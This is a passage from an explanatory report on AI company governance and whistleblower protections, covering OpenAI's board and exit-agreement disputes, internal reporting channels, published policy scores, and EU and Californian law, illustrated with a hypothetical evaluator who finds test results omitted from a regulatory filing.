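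These cases may help anyone checking a committee most by encouraging boards to keep records. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, and the Blue Bell claim relied on what was missing from them. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm, concluded that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders. In 2025, Delaware narrowed the right of inspection, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. A director who raises a concern only by telephone may later find it hard to prove that they raised it.

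### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine in India. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint group of OpenAI and Microsoft staff, was supposed to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft went ahead without the group's approval.

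Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself and said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It accepted that the joint safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later. So the companies no longer dispute that the tests lacked prior approval, though Microsoft's description makes them sound minor.

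OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. Hagey also reported that at a meeting that winter, chief executive Sam Altman said the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the evidence and found approval for only one. These reports do not establish whether someone hid the facts or got them wrong.

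The safety board had authority on paper, but Microsoft could start a test without its approval. A developer can prevent this by having the system that gives users access to a model block access until someone has entered an approval. An auditor can also compare a list of every live test with a list of approvals and their dates. An approval dated after a test began is a warning sign even if the test was harmless, because by then refusing approval would mean admitting that the company had broken its own rule.

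### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Toner, one of the four, later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

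The board had no safety committee then, and much of its information came from individual executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. In a deposition that became public in late 2025, he said most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of her accounts with the people involved. Independent auditors could have tested those claims before the directors acted on them.

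The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Many staff also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors gave almost no details of their reasons, so they had little to persuade anyone with. Altman returned after five days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board.

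Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that the episode showed AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, disagreed in the same magazine. They pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board had acted because trust had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal, and his conduct did not require it.

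The two accounts are closer than they sound. A board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem, even if no particular product is dangerous. But the dismissal may have been a poor response, since the directors had not secured the support of staff or Microsoft. Dismissing a chief executive is also too drastic for most disagreements over a model. Schuett notes that shortly afterwards OpenAI published a safety framework that let the board overrule management on certain decisions, and its safety committee can now halt a single release.

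Staff and investors would still lose money if the committee used that power, and OpenAI has not reported the committee using it against the executives' wishes. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders cannot check what the old directors knew or whether the new directors would learn of it sooner.

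## Setting up internal reporting

OpenAI's directors heard about the GPT-4 test in India only because an employee mentioned it in a hallway. A reporting channel gives staff a more dependable way to reach the board. But few people will use one if they have signed a contract under which speaking up could cost them their savings, so a company should fix these contracts before it sets up a channel.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

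In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

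Many employers offer extra severance pay in return for a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity that departing staff already had if they didn't sign one. Business Insider cites an employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, who called the threat "egregious and unusual". Start-up staff often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, so they stood to lose much of their pay for years of work.

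Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have" (statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed April 2023 incorporation papers that gave the company holding OpenAI's equity almost unlimited power to take equity back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treats the incorporation papers as a sign that Altman knew. They prove only that he had the chance to know, since executives sign many long documents without reading every clause.

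OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first story. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. It also removed those clauses from its standard departure papers. As a private company, it could still put pressure on former employees by excluding them from the share sales that turn equity into cash. In June 2024 it said it would treat current and former staff alike in those sales.

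OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat of losing it could still silence people. A former tester with doubts about a model would have to weigh raising them against the risk to her equity, and if she kept quiet, nobody would know she had anything to report.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. According to *The Washington Post*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. According to Transformer, OpenAI denied that it had stopped anyone from going to regulators.

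The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact breaks the rule. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for a warning to witnesses in internal investigations, although it knew of nobody the warning had stopped from contacting it. KBR had told the witnesses that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter outside the company without the legal department's approval.

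The rule also covers private companies, which OpenAI was at the time. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that let former staff contact the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so. The allegations against OpenAI were similar to both cases, so if they were accurate, the SEC had a plausible case. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. The Information reports that OpenAI has since removed the exit policy.

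Rule 21F-17 protects only contact with the SEC about securities law, which leaves a large gap for AI safety. If a tester thinks a model could help someone make a pathogen, the rule protects her when she tells the SEC that her employer misled investors about that danger, but not when she takes the same evidence to a health agency.

### What the agreements say now

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses can limit some public disclosures but exempt internal reports and reports to regulators. It also said that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. An employee who wants to leave on good terms may still feel pressure to accept such a deal.

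Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta, by contrast, obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. AI researchers at Meta can see from the case that the company enforces non-disparagement agreements, even though the memoir is not about AI safety.

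The Future of Life Institute also scored companies on whether they explicitly state that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. Anthropic and Google each scored 9 out of 10, OpenAI scored 7, and Meta, xAI and Mistral scored 0. A zero may simply mean that the institute found no information, in which case an employee with a safety concern would not find any either.

Under Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive, no employment contract or company policy can waive the directive's rights. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects. A company should still write an exemption for protected disclosures into its own agreements in plain words, since employees are more likely to read their contract than the statute. The exemption should state that employees may contact an authority without asking or telling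 the company, and may keep any reward. The company should also send it to people who left under the old terms, since they may not know the terms have changed.

### Why the internal channel matters

Most people report inside the company first. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based group that supports insiders at AI companies, cites SEC figures from 2021. About 75% of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases had reported internally first, but so had those in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

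If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25 ≈ 6.3). The groups differ, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a large gap would not be surprising, because an employer that doesn't know about a report cannot easily punish the person who made it. A company that wants to hear about problems before regulators do therefore has to make its internal channel safe enough that employees will choose to use it first.

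### What the law requires of the channel

The Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. Companies with fewer than 250 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports, and any company may hire an outside provider to run its channel. Workers must be able to report in writing, orally or both, and someone who reports orally can ask for a meeting in person.

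Only authorised staff may learn who made the report, unless that person explicitly agrees or the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. The same rule covers details that would identify the person. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, perhaps three people have seen the raw logs of the power-grid test. Asking for that log alone would almost identify the tester, so an investigator could ask for ten logs that include it.

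The company must choose an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. A recital lists possible choices for smaller companies, including a compliance officer, a legal officer, the chief audit executive or a member of the board. The handler must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Feedback means telling the person who made the report what the company has done or plans to do, and why. Saying that the investigation is still under way can be enough if the company gives reasons.

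The Directive leaves each member state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to accept them from employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use the internal process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to write to someone it cannot identify, such as an online mailbox that the reporter opens with a case number and password.

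SB 53 also requires the company to share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director does not receive a report that accuses them of wrongdoing, but this exclusion applies only if the employee makes an accusation. If Larkfield's tester writes only that three successful runs are missing from the launch document, she has accused nobody, and the chief executive who approved the launch still receives her report. The reporting form should therefore ask whether any officer or director took part in the decision, even if the employee does not think that person did anything wrong.

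The indicators in Measure 8.3 of the Code are less precise but come closer to measuring whether the channel works. Besides the yearly notice and the absence of retaliation, two others are that anonymous surveys find staff know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk, and that staff actively use the channels and the company acts on reports appropriately. A company could meet every deadline in the Directive and still do badly on these two. The Code does not specify how many reports or what survey result would be enough. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

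### A report on 1 March

Suppose both laws apply to Larkfield and the tester files her report on 1 March, four weeks before the launch. The table compares the latest dates the laws allow with the dates under an urgent route that Larkfield could add.

| Date | What the law requires | What the urgent route would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Nothing yet | The committee's chair and the head of internal audit receive the full report |
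| 5 March | Nothing yet | An auditor has compared the launch document with the raw logs |
| 8 March | Acknowledgement under the Directive | The committee decides whether to hold the release |
| 29 March | Nothing; planned release date | The release goes ahead only if the committee has closed the report |
| 1 April | First monthly update under SB 53 | The tester already has an answer |
| 8 June | Feedback under the Directive | The same |
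| 30 June | Directors have seen the report under SB 53, if their last quarterly briefing was before 1 March | The same |

Larkfield could therefore obey both laws and still not give the tester feedback until ten weeks after the release. Its directors might learn of her report three weeks after that. Acknowledging the report sooner would help only a little. The three months run from the acknowledgement, so even acknowledging it on 1 March would move the feedback deadline only to 1 June.

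These deadlines are reasonable for most workplace reports. A fraud investigation may need three months of interviews and bank records, and the delay usually doesn't increase the loss. When a report concerns a model, the company can lose its best chance to prevent harm while the investigation runs. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get them back.

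The urgent route should be open to any report that a model may be more dangerous than the company's documents show, if the company plans to release the model soon or its staff already use it. The person reporting should choose whether to mark the report as urgent. If the handler chose, a cautious lawyer in that role could treat a missing test result as routine and return the report to the three-month schedule.

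The chair should receive the report itself, since a summary could repeat the problem the tester is reporting. Larkfield should name the chair and the head of internal audit in advance as people authorised to read reports, so that forwarding one does not break confidentiality. Neither needs the tester's name to check 40 test runs, and they can send any questions through the anonymous mailbox.

Executives could object that a single employee might stop any launch by filing a report the evening before. This would be a real drawback, particularly at a company with thousands of staff and strong disagreements about safety. Larkfield could limit it by letting the chair lift the hold within a day if the report is plainly unfounded or repeats something the committee has already considered. The chair should record the reason. An employee who knowingly files a false report loses the protection given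 to those who make honest mistakes. A delay of a few days also seems minor compared with directors learning of the problem from a newspaper.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a revised policy under which OpenAI acknowledges reports within two business days and gives updates within 30 days. Reports about AI safety have their own category and may go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Larkfield's tester could wait two days for an acknowledgement, but she could not wait 30 days for an update. The route's value depends on whether safety reports always reach the committee or only when someone in management sends them.

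### What the companies publish

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI wanted outsiders to see who may report, what they may report, how each company investigates and what protection it offers. OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements and an open letter from current and former AI staff. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, when Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still had not published a full one.

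One company, which The Information does not name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, which are the usual reason for secrecy at AI companies. That seems right, since an address for complaints and a list of deadlines would not help a rival train a model.

The July 2026 index scores nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features of their policies. The scores are based on survey answers and public documents. The grade in the last column covers governance more broadly, including company structure and how each company has treated people who reported concerns.

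| Company | Scope | Anonymous reports | Who receives reports | Policy score | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Breaches of its safety framework; a separate, unpublished policy covers the rest | Yes, with two-way contact | The officer responsible for the framework, or the president if the report is about that officer (December 2025 version) | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; the survey answers also cover framework breaches | Two-way contact not shown | Several contacts in the code of conduct | 5.6 | C− |
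| OpenAI | Breaches of law, company policy or its safety framework, and serious safety risks | Yes; two-way contact not shown | Managers, HR, legal, compliance, the board or an outside provider | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | Its code of conduct; a procedure for framework breaches is in development | Promised for framework breaches | For framework breaches, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | 4.7 | D+ |
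| xAI | No public policy | Unclear | Unclear | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | No public policy | The company says it has an anonymous channel | Unclear | 0.5 | F |

Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. For the index as a whole, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F.

The scores have risen quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) gave OpenAI the highest score, 3.6, Anthropic and Meta 2.4, and Google DeepMind 1.5. By the following winter, the institute gave Google 4.9, although the company had still not published a full policy. Google's score probably rose only because it had told the institute more. Even the best score of 2026 is well below the 8.35 the institute gave ISO 37002, the international guideline on whistleblowing systems, in 2025.

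Mistral's low score reflects how little it publishes. As a French company with hundreds of staff, it has to run a channel that meets the Directive, and it may run a good one.

Anthropic does best on reports about AI safety, scoring 10 out of 10 on every item in that group. Since February 2026, its staff can also ask informally whether something might breach the framework, which helps a tester who is unsure whether a rewritten prompt counts. But Anthropic scored 0 on deadlines for both acknowledging a report and giving feedback, so the tester could not learn from its published policy when to expect an answer. SB 53 at least entitles staff who manage these risks to monthly updates.

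OpenAI has the opposite profile. It scored 10 on both deadlines and on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. But its survey answers leave two gaps. OpenAI did not tick misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public as a concern the policy explicitly covers, though an employee could perhaps report one as a breach of law. It also did not list former employees, whom its exit agreements had threatened, among the people the policy protects from retaliation.

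### How a channel fails

The most common worry is that reports go to someone with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's December 2025 policy sent reports about its safety framework to Jared Kaplan, the executive responsible for it. Reports about him went to the president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Meta plans to send reports of framework breaches to its chief AI officer, who leads the work on its models. Transformer criticised OpenAI for running its channel through the legal team that would defend the company if the whistleblower sued. The Future of Life Institute scored companies on having an impartial recipient, giving Google 8 out of 10, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI and Meta 3 each.

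Neither the employee nor the board can tell whether these executives handle every report fairly, though the executives do understand the framework better than an outside hotline would. An auditor can check whether the company upholds complaints about junior staff but almost never those about executives. A simple remedy is to send each report to two people with different bosses, such as the framework officer and the head of internal audit.

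A lack of reports is harder to interpret. NAVEX, the company whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports, found a median of roughly 1.6 reports per 100 employees across its customers in 2023, mostly about ordinary workplace matters. At that rate, a developer with 2,000 staff would expect about 32 reports a year, so if it received none, staff probably do not know about the channel or do not trust it. A safety team of 100 would expect 1.6 reports, and if reports arrive independently, it would have about a one in five chance of making none (e^−1.6 ≈ 0.20). A year without reports from one team therefore proves little. The survey in Measure 8.3 is a better test because it also reaches people who had something to report and decided not to.

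An average response time can hide slow answers. Suppose Larkfield resolves 30 complaints about expenses in a week each, but takes three months to resolve one about a model. Its average is then about ten days, which looks excellent. The committee should ask to see the longest cases and ask how many reports about a release the company resolved before the release went ahead.

A channel can also be prompt and independent but have investigators who lack the skill to investigate. If a lawyer asks the team lead why he rewrote the prompt, and he says the first one gave too many hints, the lawyer may be unable to judge whether it did. OpenAI says its investigators may consult its own AI experts in confidence and hire outside experts without management's approval. Outside experts are important because the best internal expert on a test is often a colleague of the person who ran it.

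Retaliation often comes months after a case has closed, as a poor review or a cancelled project. The institute looked for a commitment to keep checking on whistleblowers for at least 12 months after an investigation, and all nine companies scored 0. A company could compare the pay, reviews and departures of people who reported with those of their colleagues. A handful of cases a year is too few to show much statistically, so someone independent should also ask each whistleblower how they are being treated.

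None of the nine publishes regular figures on how its channel performs. AIWI reports that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own system, and had earlier shared some usage information with the research organisation METR. Microsoft and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. A developer could start by publishing the number of reports, the share made anonymously, the time taken to respond and the number of cases that led to a change.

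Internal audit can test the reporting system now by filing a report about an invented problem with a real model and telling only the committee's chair that it is a test. It can then record who opens the report, how many days a response takes and whether the name on the report leaks.

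## Reporting to authorities or the public in the EU

Employees in the EU may report to an authority without first using their company's own channel, and in a few situations they may go straight to the press. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets out the conditions. It is a minimum standard that each member state writes into its own law.

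### Who has protection, and for what

The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, volunteers, shareholders and company directors. A board risk committee member or an outside evaluator whom the company hired to examine a model therefore has the same protection as a tester when going to the authorities. Former staff keep the protection for what they learned at the company, and job applicants have it for what they learned during recruitment.

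The Directive also forbids retaliation against the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, and against anyone at work who helps with the report. These helpers must be individuals, not support organisations, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website.

The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the Directive covers. The Directive's annex is an exhaustive list, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2019), so the AI Act needed Article 87 to bring its own rules within the Directive. A breach can be an unlawful act or an act that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. People can also report attempts to hide a breach and breaches that are very likely to happen. National rules on classified information and lawyers' confidentiality still apply.

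To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. A reasonable mistake about either does not remove the protection. For example, a tester who honestly misreads a log is still protected if a careful colleague could have misread it too.

### Choosing between an authority and the press

Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work, but they cannot make internal reporting a condition of protection. An employee can use the company's channel, go to a national authority, or do both at once. Under Article 6(4), people who report to EU bodies such as the AI Office are protected on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities.

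A national authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If it has no power over the matter, it must pass the report to an authority that does and tell the person who made the report that it has done so.

The conditions for going public are much narrower. One way to meet them is to report to an authority first and publish only if nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed. Article 15 requires this report to an authority, though Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough. An employee who relied on their summary could lose her protection.

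A whistleblower can publish at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also publish at once if reporting to the authority would probably expose her to retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence. According to Koivula and Koch, member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently and often treat publication as a last resort.

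### The burden of proof and the remedies

Suppose an employer demotes a tester six weeks after she writes to an authority. Evidence of its motives is mostly in managers' messages, which she cannot see. Under the Directive, she has to show only that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds.

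Forbidden retaliation includes threats, poor references and industry-wide blacklisting. Blacklisting could end a career in frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies do the same work.

The whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. For example, a tester could copy a log she is allowed to open, but she could face prosecution if she broke into a colleague's account to get it.

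National courts must provide full compensation and can grant interim relief, a temporary order that might keep someone in her job until the case ends. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and back pay among the remedies. Member states must also penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct a report, reveal a whistleblower's identity or bring lawsuits to harass her.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

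The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first to specialise in AI, but AIWI advised on the channel's policies and so is not a neutral source.

According to the European Commission, the AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. This makes the tool more useful than an anonymous letter, because an investigator can ask, for example, which of 500 test logs to open.

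According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report and 14 to say whether it has the power to deal with it. It has three months to give feedback, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI adds that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI says it cannot verify how well these safeguards work in practice.

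The tool accepts reports about banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The AI Office's separate complaints tool would be no use to most staff at a frontier developer. It is open to anyone, but it requires a name and contact details, and the European Commission excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. A third channel covers those articles, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that it is for companies that build products on someone else's model.

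The AI Office does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures, where they have them, on the reports their authorities receive, but it does not require the AI Office to do the same.

### The gap before August 2026

For the first eight months of the Commission's whistleblower tool, people who used it had no specific legal protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so there could already be breaches to report, but Article 87, which provides that protection, did not take effect until 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that, until then, the law would not stop employers from retaliating against staff who broke non-disclosure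 agreements to make a report. People who used the tool had to rely on the AI Office to keep their identity secret.

Some reports qualified anyway, because a weakness in an AI product may also break older rules on data protection or network security. AIWI argued more broadly that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive already covered it. That seems doubtful, because the Directive's annex lists the laws it covers, and Article 87 would have had little purpose if the AI Act had been among them from the start.

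The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not extend the gap, because Article 87 follows the Act's general start date, which they left unchanged. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendments' entry into force to 27 July, six days before Article 87 was due to apply. They postponed duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and set a date of 2 December 2026 for two new bans and for the marking of content by existing systems. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), gives the Act's "imminent general application" as a reason for urgency.

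The law is less clear about people who reported during the gap. Suppose a tester wrote to the AI Office in March 2026 and her employer dismissed her in September. The dismissal came after the protection began, but the Directive protects her only if she had reasonable grounds to think her report was within its scope when she made it, and the Commission had told her it was not. A second report in August about a continuing breach would have put her in a stronger position.

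### An evaluator in Paris

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has signed the Code and now sells its model in the EU. As before, the model succeeded in 3 of 20 runs in the first batch of the power-grid test and in none of 20 in the second. Nobody has used the model in an attack. An evaluator in Larkfield's Paris office sees that the company's Model Report to the AI Office includes only the second batch.

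She first needs a breach of the AI Act to report. The omission probably breaks the Code, which requires a Model Report to include all the test results needed to understand the risks, but the Code is not law. Article 55 of the Act requires Larkfield to document its adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model do something dangerous. Article 53 requires technical documentation that includes evaluation results. If the first batch is missing from those records as well, her case is strong.

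Her case is weaker if Larkfield kept proper records and omitted the batch only from the Model Report. She could argue that the company failed to assess the risk properly, or that hiding the result from the regulator defeats the purpose of Article 55. No court appears to have decided the question. She doesn't have to win the argument, though, because reasonable grounds are enough.

French law also helps her, because since 2022 it has protected people who report threats to the general interest as well as breaches of EU law, provided they act in good faith and receive no direct payment for reporting. If a judge found that the omission broke no rule, she could still argue that a concealed ability to attack power grids threatens the public.

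She could begin with Larkfield's internal channel, which might get the Model Report corrected within days. But if someone left the result out on purpose, an internal report could also give that person time to alter the logs.

Reporting to a national authority would probably add a step, since only the AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection. Under Article 6(4), national authorities and the AI Office now look equal in the protection they offer, so practical help is the better reason to contact a French body. The Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority, examines whistleblowers' complaints and mediates disputes. The Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, a coalition of 30 civil society organisations, offers legal, psychological and financial support.

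The AI Office's tool therefore looks like her best route. She can upload the log of the first batch and point out that the Model Report omits it. The office can then demand Larkfield's test records and, according to Mondaq, may evaluate the model itself if the answer is insufficient. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. If Larkfield omitted the first batch there too, the breach would no longer be in doubt.

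The office should ask for every cybersecurity test of the model, so that its request does not reveal her as the source. If Larkfield identified her anyway, she would still be protected, because the Directive covers anonymous reporters who are later identified.

Anonymity is good protection against retaliation, but it could make retaliation harder to prove in a lawsuit. The presumption of retaliation applies only if she shows that she made the report, so she should keep a copy of it and retain access to the inbox. Larkfield could also reply that it did not know who the whistleblower was and therefore could not have been punishing her.

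Going straight to a newspaper would be risky. The Directive might still protect her even though nobody has been hurt, because it mentions the risk of irreversible damage. If Larkfield were about to publish the model's weights, she could argue that nobody would be able to recall them. But if the model runs only on Larkfield's servers, the AI Office can still order restrictions, and a court might well ask why she did not go there first. It is unsettled how courts will apply "imminent or manifest danger" to a capability seen only in tests.

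She could also report to the AI Office and publish later if it took no appropriate action within three months, or six months in a justified case. It is unclear whether an investigation she cannot see would count as appropriate action. Whenever she publishes, she should describe the missing result without including the prompts that produced it. The Directive excuses only disclosures she reasonably believes are necessary to reveal the breach, and revealing it does not require publishing a working method of attacking a power grid.

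### The same evaluator in San Francisco

If she did the same job in San Francisco under a Californian contract, the AI Act would still bind Larkfield. The Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The omission would be the same possible breach, and the AI Office could demand the same records. People who work outside the EU can also use the whistleblower tool.

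She loses protection against her employer. AIWI says that the Directive's protection depends on whether EU law governs the employment contract. Koivula and Koch describe a somewhat wider test that also protects someone who works in the EU on a foreign contract. The Directive has no article on its territorial reach, so courts may have to decide whether it covers people who divide their time between offices. The evaluator in San Francisco has no EU protection under either test.

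Larkfield could dismiss her without justifying the dismissal to a French court. It could also sue her in California for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and the Directive's immunity would not bind the American judge. Talking to a newspaper would be more dangerous still, since she would give up the secrecy the AI Office offers and gain nothing under EU law. American law might protect her, but she should check before she sends anything to Brussels, because protection for reporting to an American authority may not cover reporting to a European one.

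She is in much the same position as her Paris colleague before August 2026. The tool can keep her identity secret, but EU law cannot protect her if it becomes known.

AIWI compares the AI Office's whistleblower tool to the US SEC's programme, which gave about 20% of its rewards in 2021 to people outside the United States. This shows that foreigners will report to a regulator they trust, but the SEC pays for successful tips and the AI Office does not, so a Californian employee would risk her job for no financial reward.

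### Where the protection runs out

The AI Office invites some reports that the Directive doesn't protect. According to the wording AIWI quotes, the Office uses its tool to invite information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break a rule. For example, an employee might report that Larkfield's limit for cyberattacks is too lax, then learn that no EU law sets a stricter one and that the Directive therefore may not protect the report.

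Supporters of the Directive can reply that Article 55 is broad enough to cover most serious dangers and that member states may go further, as France has. This argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a risk that comes only from internal use would qualify.

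An employee in doubt can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The AI Office also offers advice on whether its tool is the right channel. The office could also state plainly on the tool's first page that the law may not protect everyone whose report the tool accepts.

National laws are another weak point. Every member state had adopted one by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found that several needed improvement, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports. Ireland hosts the European offices of many American technology companies, but it had not designated a specialist body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

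Article 87 may also take effect unevenly across member states. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private employers, so a whistleblower normally relies on the national law that implements it. If that law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that she has no protection. She could answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly, and that national judges must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can. Her argument seems stronger, but few employees would want to be the first to test it in court.

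The Commission can take a member state to court over a defective law. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for adopting its whistleblower law late. But these cases take years, and the money does not go to whistleblowers who lost their jobs.

The Commission can fine Larkfield for breaching the AI Act, but only a national court can reverse the evaluator's dismissal or award her compensation. She would have to bring that case herself, against an employer with far more money, although the presumption of retaliation and interim relief make it easier. If she reports anonymously, she may not need to sue.

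The Directive's geographical limit affects the most people. Most frontier developers are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London, also outside the EU, so the Directive mainly protects staff at Mistral and in the EU offices of foreign companies. A single employee in Paris or Dublin with access to a shared test log could expose an omission, but companies can restrict that access, and many have good security reasons to do so.

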